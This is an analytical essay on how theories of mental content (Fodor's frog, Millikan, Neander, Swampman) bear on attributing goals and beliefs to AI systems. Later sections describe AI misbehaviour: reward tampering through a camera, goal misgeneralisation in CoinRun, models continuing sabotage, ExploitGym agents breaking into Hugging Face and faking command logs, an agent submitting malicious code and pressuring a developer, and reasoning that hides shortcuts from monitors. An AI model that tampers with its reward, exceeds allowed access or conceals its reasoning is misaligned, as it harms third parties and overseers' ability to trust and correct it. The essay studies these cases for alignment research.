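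Theories that use history to fix content developed out of a simpler idea, that a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. The fox has caused the state that cats usually cause, so on the simple theory the state means "a cat or a small fox", and Joan is right. The theory implies that nobody could be wrong, because whatever caused a mistake would become part of the content. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, since it makes every content a list of alternatives joined by "or".

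Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, compares what would happen if each causal link broke. Foxes trigger Joan's state only because cats do. If cats stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, but if she got better glasses and foxes stopped triggering it, cats still would. So the state means "cat", and a fox that triggers it causes an error. This theory relies on what would happen rather than on history. Its weak point is explaining why the fox link depends on the cat link without assuming that the state already means "cat".

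### Error as a failure of function

Teleological theories explain error through biological function. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the account of function that most of them adopt: a trait's function is what earlier examples of it did that led natural selection to favour it. A trait can have a function that it fails to perform. The entry gives the example of a man's pineal gland, which has the function of secreting melatonin even if a malfunction stops it from secreting any. Similarly, a brain state could have the function of registering cats and sometimes occur when no cat is present.

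Fred Dretske based his theory on a relation he called indication. A state R indicates a condition C if C holds and, given certain background conditions, the probability of C when R occurs is 1. A state can't indicate a condition that doesn't hold, so indication can't be mistaken. To account for error, Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents the condition it has the function of indicating, and misrepresents when it occurs without that condition.

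He tested the proposal on ocean bacteria that thrive only where there is no oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into oxygen-free sediment. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up into water with oxygen, which kills them. If the function of their magnets is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, the bacteria have made a mistake. But the magnets helped the bacteria find the sediment by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field. They still do that near a bar magnet, so if that is their function, there was no mistake.

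Giving the bacteria a light sensor as well wouldn't help, because their state might then represent "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske concluded that a creature needs to be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. There is then no fixed list of signals for its state to indicate, and the only constant is the distant condition that the signals reveal. This seems to imply that innate perception can never be mistaken, which is hard to believe. Dretske later appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

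### What the frog snaps at

The best-known test case is a frog that darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Fodor assumed for the sake of argument that the flies and the small, dark, moving things in the frog's surroundings are the same things. A frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at small, dark, moving things will then snap at the same targets and leave the same number of offspring. Natural selection can't favour either frog, because it acts only through differences in survival and reproduction.

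Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 targets are specks of grit. A frog that snapped only at flies would waste less effort and might outbreed the others. But if every frog in the pond snaps at both flies and grit, selection has no such frog to favour. Selection for one response over another requires an environment that separates the two properties and some animals that respond to the difference.

Even if the pond contained grit, a second difficulty would remain, because selection favours a trait for a whole chain of effects. Karen Neander gives the example of antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin that took up more oxygen. This let them move to higher ground, where richer pasture made them healthier and more likely to reproduce. Similarly, selection favoured the frog's detector because it responded to small, dark, moving things and because this response got the frog fed. A theory has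 to specify which link in the chain provides the content.

Ruth Millikan chooses the link that matters to the consumer, her name for the part of a system that uses a signal. The frog's visual system produces the signal, and its prey-catching mechanism consumes it. That mechanism's function is to feed the frog, and when it did so in the past, helping frogs to survive, the signal coincided with food. The signal therefore means that there is frog food at that place and time, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. A signal doesn't have to be reliable to have a meaning. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover, and a false alarm only wastes their energy. The splash means danger because diving helped past beavers when there was danger.

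Neander chooses the link the detector responds to. Selection can favour a visual system only for sensitivities that past visual systems had, and no frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutritional value. The eye responds to size, darkness and movement, so the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there. A frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore seen correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. Error is still possible, because frogs with certain kinds of brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs.

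Nicholas Agar and Manolo Martínez have proposed compromises. Agar combines the two contents, while Martínez thinks the signal is about the natural kind that explains why the frog's targets are usually small, dark, moving and nutritious all at once.

| Theory | What the frog's signal means | A healthy frog snaps at a pellet | A brain-damaged frog snaps at a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | There is food | Mistake | Mistake |
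| Neander | There is something small, dark and moving | No mistake | Mistake |
| Agar | There is small, dark, moving food | Mistake | Mistake |
| Martínez | There is a fly | Mistake | Mistake |

Neander objects that Millikan's method makes the content absurdly detailed. An infected fly wouldn't have helped the frog, and neither would a healthy one with a crow nearby, so by Millikan's method the signal should mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the signal could mean this only if the frog's visual system were sensitive to something that carried information about infections and crows, and it isn't. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the content depend partly on what the visual system can detect, which is Neander's own approach.

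Pietroski (1992) invented a case in which the two approaches clearly conflict. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs when they see red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, B means that there are no snorf about. Pietroski objects that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them, and that a kimu might not recognise a snorf standing in front of it. On Neander's theory, B means that there is something red.

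Millikan accepts the conclusion about the kimu and says that what a state represents may differ from what causes it. A tortoise can represent that food is in a certain direction, although it can't see that something is nutritious. Carolyn Price adds that a desire to avoid snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than a desire to see red. Both sides agree about what the kimu would do if they saw the flag. They disagree about whether a state's content is what triggers it or what made it worth having, and no experiment on the kimu could resolve that.

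This may be why assessments of these theories differ so much. The Stanford Encyclopedia says the theories have ample resources to deal with Fodor's frog, whereas *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that nobody has offered a convincing solution. Each theory gives a definite answer, but the answers conflict. Dennett sees no harm in leaving the content of a frog's signal indeterminate. Bergman (2021) agrees, and compares the indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness.

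### How far away the content lies

The disjunction problem concerns rival things in the world, such as flies and pellets. A separate problem arises from the chain of causes between a fly and a frog's brain. Light bounces off the fly and forms an image on the retina, which makes nerves fire. The light at the eye and the retinal image are proximal causes of the frog's signal, and the fly is a distal cause. Every fly the frog sees produces a retinal image, so even in a pond that contains only flies, we can ask why the signal is about a fly and not about a retinal image.

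Perception seems to be about distal things. A woman who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object at a distance. If she represented only a pattern on her retina, she wouldn't walk over to sit on the chair.

Millikan's theory deals with this easily, because no frog has ever lived on light or retinal images. Neander needs an extra condition, since the frog's visual system responds to the light as well as to the fly. In simplified form, her theory says that a perceptual state R represents C, and not some more proximal cause P, if

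1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C, and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to P, this was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The frog's ancestors benefited from responding to patterns of light because this was how they responded to small, dark, moving things. Neander can deny that the signal represents food, even though responding to these things was in turn how the ancestors got food, because a fly's nutritional value never causes the signal. However, *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science* points out that she restricts her theory to low-level cognition that doesn't involve concepts, so it can't be applied directly to a chatbot's beliefs about the economy.

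Goals raise a similar problem on the output side. David Papineau holds that the content of a desire is the effect that led evolution or learning to favour it. The content of a belief is then, roughly, the condition under which acting on it is guaranteed to satisfy the desire. If a man who wants food goes to the fridge, he believes that there is food in it, because that would make his trip succeed. But his desire has a series of effects: he moves his arm, he eats, his body takes up nutrients and his chances of surviving improve. Papineau picks the most immediate effect that the desire as a whole has the function of producing, which is meant to exclude nutrients and survival. Critics doubt that this picks out a single effect.

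Nicholas Shea's theory (2018) fits artificial networks better than the others because it doesn't require a clear division between a part that produces signals and a part that consumes them. Shea looks for outcomes that a system produces robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but one that also responds to light only just qualifies. Something must also have stabilised the outcome, such as natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. Finally, the system must produce the outcome using internal states that carry information about the world or mirror its structure. A state's content is the condition that helps explain past success, and the state is in error when it occurs without that condition.

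### Why success has to come apart

Training history can distinguish the two greenhouse robots, since only one of them ever succeeded by pouring liquid A. History helps less, as surroundings do, when both candidates were present throughout the life of a single system. The theorist then still needs a difference in behaviour or in success.

Neander can prefer "small, dark and moving" to "food" because a frog would snap at a dark moving speck with no food value and would ignore food that was pale and still. Millikan can prefer "food" because a frog that swallowed the speck would stay hungry. Neither needs such a speck to have existed, since an explanation of past success can depend on what would have happened without the food. But neither theory can choose between candidates that never differ, even in imaginary cases. For example, attached fly parts, like Quine's attached rabbit parts, trigger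 the same response as a fly and provide the same meal.

Training history often fails to distinguish between even ordinary candidates for what a system believes or wants. In the CoinRun experiment, for example, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so the agent succeeded at reaching the coin whenever it succeeded at reaching the end, and vice versa. In an online discussion, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan said that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out the fine-grained contents that we assume mental states have.

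Relying on history also has the odd consequence that two physically identical systems can differ in content. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself formed by a chance collision of particles. Davidson's friends wouldn't notice the substitution, but Swampman has no history, so on the standard teleological theories none of his states is about anything. Likewise, if a random number generator happened to produce the weights of a trained chatbot, the resulting network would answer every question as the chatbot does, but on these theories its states would have no content.

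Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about Swampman are mistaken. In nature, nothing so intricate arises without selection, so we are used to assuming that anything that looks as if it has a function does have one. Other philosophers, including Bence Nanay, define functions by what would benefit an organism now, so Swampman's states can have content from the start. The chatbot's accidental twin is a harder case for Nanay's theory, because it isn't clear what would benefit a chatbot.

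### What a stop-sign detector detects

Training resembles natural selection enough for these theories to seem applicable, but the two differ in important ways. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe a network that learns to recognise stop signs from two piles of photographs, one with stop signs and one without. After training, a light blinks when the network receives a photograph of a stop sign. They ask what justifies calling the network a stop-sign detector.

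The network responds to some property of the numbers that encode a photograph. Cappelen and Dever call this property S, and it is probably too complicated for people to grasp or even to express in their languages. The training shows only that most photographs in one pile have S and most in the other don't. Many properties divide the piles that way. Two networks trained on the same photographs can classify new ones slightly differently, so they must be detecting different properties. Those properties might be very different even though they match on nearly all the cases tested so far.

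Small changes to a photograph of a stop sign can remove S. Coloured tape on the sign, a slight rotation or a layer of pixels too faint for people to see may be enough to stop the light from blinking. Engineers usually call this a misclassification. Cappelen and Dever point out that the network has made a mistake only if the blinking light means that there is a stop sign. If it means that the photograph has S, the network classified the photograph correctly, and the experiment shows that it was detecting S all along.

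Neander's approach seems to favour S, because the network responds to S. Millikan's approach requires a consumer, and it isn't obvious what the consumer was. No car braked when the light blinked during training. The training program compared the network's output with a label that a person had attached to the photograph, and adjusted the network to reduce the error. If this program was the consumer, the light had to match the label to do its job. When a worker had mislabelled a stop sign, the training rewarded the network for agreeing with the worker. So the history favours the content "someone would label this a stop sign" over "this is a stop sign", unless every label was correct, in which case it favours neither.

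The labels matter even more in Cappelen and Dever's main example, in which a program called SmartCredit gives Lucie a credit score of 550 and turns down her mortgage application. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor, and adjusted it until its scores came close to the assessors'. On the approach that looks for what explains past success, 550 seems to mean that an assessor would have given Lucie 550, but the bank takes it to mean that lending to her is risky. Where the assessors were prejudiced, their scores did not match the real risk, and training pushed SmartCredit towards those scores rather than accurate ones.

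Cappelen and Dever reach the bank's conclusion by a different argument. They think nobody can find the content of an output by examining a network's internal computations, and that the content depends on external factors such as the output's causal history, much as the reference of a name does. But they also think existing theories of this kind contain details that apply only to humans. For instance, a theory that derives the content of beliefs from the content of desires can't be applied to a system that has no desires. They therefore try to find a more abstract version that fits both people and machines.

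Theories based on natural selection need a similar adjustment. In evolution, the more successful animals in a population leave more descendants. Training usually changes a single network by calculating which small changes to its weights would have reduced its error, without reproduction or competition between networks. Arguably, training still selects, because it retains what worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Justin Garson, with connections in the brain in mind, has proposed counting retention without reproduction as selection. Extending this proposal to artificial networks is natural, but the theory's verdicts then depend on a decision about what counts as selection, which the facts about frogs don't settle.

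### Contents that we have no words for

An AI system's content might really be an unfamiliar property like S rather than "stop sign". In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) consider whether AI systems could have contents that people lack. They imagine a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI system medical records, weather data, crime reports and other data, and it identifies the crucial factor, pointing to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent period of high pressure. The factor may be an unknown disease, which would only need a name. But it may also cut across our categories of disease, violence and weather so thoroughly that we couldn't work out what kind of thing it was.

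Even a system that speaks English could have alien contents, because it might use our words to express them. Quine and Davidson's method of radical translation might not help us identify these contents, because an interpreter may find no human content that groups things as the system does. The method also starts from an agent's beliefs and desires, which the system may not have.

Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to communicate with such a system. People could look for a content of their own that resembles the alien one or plays a corresponding role. They could also adopt the alien content by adding a word to their language and stipulating that it applies to whatever the system applies its category to.

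This possibility matters for any method that chooses between candidate contents, because the right one may not be on the list. But it is hard to find evidence that a system has an alien content rather than a complicated pattern of responses with no content. Usefulness is some evidence. If the AI's category kept predicting early deaths in new towns, researchers would have good reason to think that the AI had found something real. But S might also help to sort new photographs, and Cappelen and Dever treat S as a property that the network tracks, without claiming that the network means anything by it.

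### The box and the camera

Whether content is proximal or distal matters a great deal when an AI system has to learn its goal from rewards. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent will find an ambiguity in everything it learns about its goal. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is whatever number the camera records.

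The agent has to work out what its rewards depend on. In the past they have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so an agent without strong prior convictions should take both hypotheses seriously. To test which is right, it could put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera.

| | Number on the box | Number the camera sees | Reward |
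|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| With "1" on the paper | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The result refutes the hypothesis about the box. From then on, the agent would try to maximise the number the camera records, and improving the world would be a slow way to do that. The article argues that a sufficiently powerful agent would use all the energy it could get to protect its camera, leaving none for people.

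The test can't give the opposite result, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. Cohen and colleagues make the more general point that when people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". Adding a second camera wouldn't help, because the rewards would still fit the hypothesis that what counts is the number that reaches the agent, by whatever route, just as the bacteria with a light sensor might still represent "magnetic north or dim light".

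If nobody runs the test, both hypotheses lead to the same actions as long as the camera has a clear view of the box. The agent will work to improve the world, and an observer can't tell whether it wants a better world, a higher number on the box or a higher number in the camera. If the agent is still uncertain, the only fact yet about which of these it will pursue may be how it would respond to the test.

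Teleological theories don't give a single answer here either, because they depend on what counts as success. If success in training means a high reward, the camera's number explains success completely, and the number on the box matters only when the camera can see it. If success means doing what the engineers built the agent to do, the state of the world explains it. The choice doesn't arise for frogs, because nobody designed them and survival and reproduction are their only measures of success. Shea allows functions to come from design as well as from learning, so on his account an agent could have both kinds of function, and they could conflict.

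*Reward is not the optimization target* questions the assumption that an agent trained with rewards will try to get rewards. On this view, a reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions came before it. Someone who enjoys a pizza with friends becomes more likely to think of the nearby pizza shop next time, even without having reward as a goal. An agent trained with the box might similarly acquire habits that improve the world and have no interest in covering the camera. This is a fair objection to treating reward as every trained agent's goal, but it has less force against Cohen and colleagues' conclusion, which is about agents that plan and form hypotheses about what their rewards depend on.

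### Whether goals are ever so precise

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, think it is a mistake to search for an AI's exact goal. They were responding to the argument that training will probably produce schemers, AI systems that behave well only to further a hidden goal, because so many different goals would lead a system to behave well in training. They call the view behind this argument "goal realism", which holds that an AI has a true goal inside it that explains its behaviour. They prefer "goal reductionism", which holds that an AI learns many habits suited to different situations, and that people may or may not find it useful to sum these up as a goal.

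Belrose and Pope use Fodor's frog to show where goal realism leads. Fodor came to doubt natural selection itself, because he thought it couldn't produce frogs that aim at flies in particular. Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in replying that frogs have no goal that precise. They argue that representations are always somewhat fuzzy, because they are "human abstractions derived from regularities in behavior". In their view, evolution and training only have to produce systems that "behave the right way in all scenarios they are likely to encounter", and such systems are aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice.

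To show that this is achievable, they describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems, and almost all the rules that fit the 992 examples give wrong answers to most of the others, but the network still learned to add. Researchers have also deliberately trained networks that do almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on new data, so such networks exist, but ordinary training rarely produces them. This is good evidence that training often settles untested differences in the way people hope. It doesn't show that training will do so when both candidates are simple, as "the number on the box" and "the number the camera sees" are.

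Belrose and Pope also argue that finding a goal written down inside a system wouldn't settle what the system wants. They imagine a hospital program that gets many possible plans for an operation from a language model, uses another network to score how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. Although the program could be described as wanting to avoid lawsuits, it wouldn't start to blackmail the hospital's administrators if it considered vastly more plans. It would find plans that exploit quirks of the scoring network, such as telling staff to clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate.

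David Mathers replied that the argument about the frog confuses whether the frog has an inner representation with what that representation is about. A particular pattern of nerve activity might really be the frog's representation and cause it to snap, even if nothing determines whether the pattern represents flies or black dots. Indeterminate content is therefore no reason to deny that the frog has an inner state with content. Mathers also scorned the stronger view, which Belrose and Pope attribute to Rosenberg, that no mental state is truly about anything. Taken literally, that view implies that nobody has ever thought about going out to buy milk.

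Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming they were criticising, objected that explicit goals do explain what people do. He might buy a plane ticket, for example, because he wants to go to New York and represents the ticket as a way to get there. An AI system that reasoned like this would have a goal in more than a loose sense. Matthew Barnett added that even a reductionist can say that AI systems want things, and that people will deliberately build systems that pursue goals. Belrose answered that they hadn't meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals.

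That concession leaves the claim that only likely scenarios matter. This claim fits poorly with Belrose and Pope's own view, stated in a footnote, that a system's goal can't change unless its behaviour would change in some possible scenario. On that principle, two agents can behave identically in every likely scenario and still have different goals, because they would behave differently in an unlikely one. Belrose and Pope can reply that such a difference doesn't matter in practice. But a scenario that is unlikely during training may become common afterwards. An agent that has never been able to reach the camera will behave well whichever number it is pursuing, but once someone gives it a robot arm and a sheet of paper, its behaviour will depend on which number that is.

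## Experiments in which the same behaviour fitted different goals or beliefs

The best-known experiment on goals that training leaves undetermined uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past deadly obstacles to a coin at the far right. Only collecting the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on as many as its designers like. But the coin is at the far right in all of them, so training on more levels doesn't distinguish an agent that wants the coin from one that wants to reach the end.

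### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents only for getting a coin, which lay next to the wall at the right-hand end of the training levels. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end, even though there had been no mistake in the reward. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but scores badly because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

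Counting coins can hide this result, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit a coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving past it.

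When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it in the test. That was still 2,000 of 100,000 levels, which gave agents many chances to learn from the exceptions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could cope with coins anywhere. The amount of variety needed depends on the task, however. In a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the usual corner unless the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training.

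### Whether the agent wanted to go right all along

The original agent's training was over before the test began, so it already tended to run past a coin, and the test only revealed this. That doesn't show that the agent had always wanted to go right, because other descriptions also fit both the training and the test.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the tall wall at the end by letting it pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. This is good evidence that its movements were not aimed at the wall, but evidence from another part of the same system conflicts with this. During training, a component called the critic had estimated how much reward to expect in each situation, and these estimates had guided changes to the policy. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a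 coin made no discernible difference to them.

The character always starts on the left, so the agent's goal could be either to go right or to get away from the starting point. Starting the character at the right-hand end could separate these two goals. A false belief might also explain the behaviour. Perhaps the agent wants the coin but fails to recognise it in the middle of a level, or expects to find it further on. But if the presence of a coin never changes the agent's choices in any condition, this more complicated explanation adds no predictions to those of "goes right".

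Bayes' rule shows exactly how much a test can contribute. Langosco and colleagues use it in their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation. The probability of a goal R after seeing a path τ is proportional to

P(τ | R) × P(R),

where P(R) is the goal's probability before the test. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that "wants the coin" is nine times as likely as "goes right". An agent that goes right will miss the coin in about 45 per cent of levels, and a competent coin-seeker might miss it in 5 per cent. A single miss multiplies the odds in favour of "goes right" by 0.45/0.05 = 9, which makes the two goals equally likely. A second independent miss makes "goes right" nine times as likely. But if an agent that wants to get away from its starting point also misses 45 per cent of the coins, no number of misses will change the odds between that goal and "goes right".

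So moving the coin narrows down the agent's possible goals without identifying which one it has. Two of Langosco and colleagues' other experiments show how much uncertainty about the goal can remain. In one, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The reward had not specified whether colour or shape mattered, so the agent's choice is an error only if the designers meant it to collect lines.

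In the other experiment, an agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, with a reward for each chest. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. An observer who had said that the agent wanted keys would have to decide whether it wanted usable keys or anything that looked like a key.

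### Finishing someone else's sabotage

Tests of language models can similarly distinguish between two systems that have behaved alike. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether several of Anthropic's Claude models would undermine AI safety research. It found that two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused to help with such research. Someone who saw only this result would have had no reason to attribute different goals to the two models.

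AISI also tested whether models would continue a sabotage attempt that was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 per cent for Opus 4.6, both older models. Opus 4.7 never did. Like moving the coin, this test put the models in a situation where a difference between them could show in their behaviour.

The result doesn't establish that Mythos Preview wanted the research to fail. Language models learn by predicting how texts continue, so a model given a record of sabotage may carry on simply because it tends to continue the patterns it is given. Testers could check for this by giving the model other half-finished work, such as a harmless project in which every earlier step used a needlessly slow method. If the model kept using the slow method as readily as it continued the sabotage, the sabotage would be weak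 evidence of hostility to safety research. Testers could also vary whose research the sabotage would damage.

### Answer keys or knowledge of the scoring

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 began communicating on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The Decoder reported OpenAI's early account that the agents had broken in to steal solutions.

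An agent that wanted solutions and one that wanted to know how the automated scorer worked could both have searched Hugging Face's private data. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to work out which goal these agents had. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

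The strongest evidence was that within hours of setting up the board, the agents already knew how to produce the flag for any task. One agent confirmed the method against a real flag. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's targets are impossible, and many agents were confident that theirs was one of them, so they had no reason to think there was a legitimate solution to steal.

The agents thought they had no way to use the flags. After reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. They even warned newcomers not to look at the flags, which would have been pointless if the scorer checked only the flag. But OpenAI's scorer made no such check of the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

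An observer who assumed that the agents knew the real scoring rules would have misread their goal. Agents that had the answers and knew they would pass had no need to attack anyone, so an attack would have seemed to serve some goal other than passing. According to Rawat and Rust, economists make this kind of assumption, known as rational expectations. Its weakness is that an observer who rules out false beliefs in advance has to explain all odd behaviour by the agents' goals.

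METR also had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer or its code, and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The classifying agents judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. METR cautions that the main motive was often ambiguous, since an attacker might want another agent's transcript for reasons other than copying a solution.

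These percentages are weaker evidence than the fact that the agents already had the flags. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, made the classifications, and METR did not have time to check them carefully. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had faked the record of a command or its result, although all the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests.

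Both motives may have been means to something else. An agent could want to understand the scorer so that it would pass, or so that other agents would. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to give the others information, which looks like concern for the group. But many of these agents had already seen an improperly obtained flag and thought this would disqualify them, so they may have felt they had little to lose. One agent agreed to end its run early with a large budget left, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another removed its own experiment minutes before submitting because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

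Investigators could distinguish these goals in a rerun by truthfully telling some agents that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that wanted only to pass should submit their flags and stop, while those that wanted to help others might stay to tell them. Investigators could also compare volunteers that thought they were disqualified with volunteers that didn't, to learn how much they cared about the group. METR couldn't run such tests on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. The available evidence may therefore still fit more than one account of the model's goals, even if its weights determine how it would have behaved in every rerun.

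### Telling a model that its target is real

AISI had its own incident the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off to see what they can do. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

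The agent may not have thought it was attacking a real person. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent described GitHub, which hosted the project, as "genuinely real" but apparently concluded that the developers were part of the test. AISI therefore replayed the scenario in simulation and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation, but the attack rate did not fall.

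This result fits both a model that didn't believe the message and one that believed it but didn't care. Suppose an agent gains 1 from an attack and loses h if the attack harms a real person. If it thinks the target is real with probability p, its expected loss is p × h, and it attacks whenever this is less than 1. The table gives invented figures for two such agents.

| | Doubts the message | Believes it but cares little |
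|---|---|---|
| Loss from harming a real person, h | 20 | 0.5 |
| Probability that the target is real, before the message | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected loss before the message | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| Probability that the target is real, after the message | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Expected loss after the message | 0.6 | 0.475 |
| Attacks before and after | Yes | Yes |

As with the neighbours and their umbrellas, the choice depends on a probability multiplied by a utility, so it can't reveal either one alone.

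Testers could tell the two agents apart by giving them better evidence that the target was real. The agent that doubts the message would stop attacking once it thought the probability that the target was real was above 0.05, since 0.05 × 20 = 1, while the agent that cares little would attack even if it were certain. Testers could also add a decision that affects nobody's welfare. For instance, they could ask the agent to file its notes in one of two ways, one correct if the maintainer is real and the other correct if the maintainer is simulated, and score it for choosing correctly. The doubting agent should file the notes as if the maintainer were simulated, and the other agent as if the maintainer were real. This borrows Tsakas's idea of testing a belief with a bet on something the person has no other stake in.

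Offering an equally effective but harmless way to finish the task would be less useful. Both agents in the table would take the harmless option, because each expects at least some loss from an attack.

AISI also asked the model directly about its situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. This counts against the idea that it simply disbelieved what it had been told. But a question can prompt a judgement the model would not otherwise have made. It might know that the person is real, in the sense that it answers correctly, and still not use this knowledge during the task.

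Testers could examine this third possibility by asking the model the question during a run, just before it can attack. If the question alone makes attacks rarer, the model probably had the information and wasn't using it. If the model answers that a real person will be hurt and attacks anyway, indifference becomes more likely.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found that during the task the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. The conclusion was convenient and the reasons for it were bad, which suggests that the goal may be influencing the belief. One could test this by keeping the evidence about the target the same and varying what the model could gain from each conclusion. If the model judged a person to be simulated when this would permit an attack, but real when its task was to help the maintainer, its stated belief would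 depend on its goals as well as its evidence. In that case, "it did not believe the person was real" would no longer be a separate explanation from "it did not care".

The model's answers might also vary so much between settings that no single probability would predict its choices. In that case, whether it believed the person was real might be indeterminate, not just hard for AISI to discover.

The replays are limited evidence because the message in them was false. The target was simulated, so a model that doubted the message was right. In the original incident, the developers were real. Testers can't make the message true without exposing an uninvolved person to an attack.

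Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible advice for deciding whether to trust a model, since the same kind of reasoning had already led to an attack on real people. To improve the model, developers also need to know why it behaved badly. It needs better judgement about its evidence if it is too quick to assume it is in a simulation, but different goals if it doesn't care about the people it harms. Järviniemi and colleagues report similar results for models from other developers.

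### Whether a model's own account breaks the tie

METR and AISI both relied partly on what the models wrote about their reasons. Written reasoning can distinguish between goals that fit the same actions, but training can change what a model writes more than it changes what the model does.

Suppose developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. Before the penalty, it takes shortcuts in 40 of every 100 tasks and mentions 30 of them. Afterwards, it takes shortcuts in 35 and mentions 5. The number of shortcuts would have fallen by one-eighth, but someone who counted only the mentioned ones would think it had fallen by five-sixths. Unmentioned shortcuts would have tripled, from 10 to 30.

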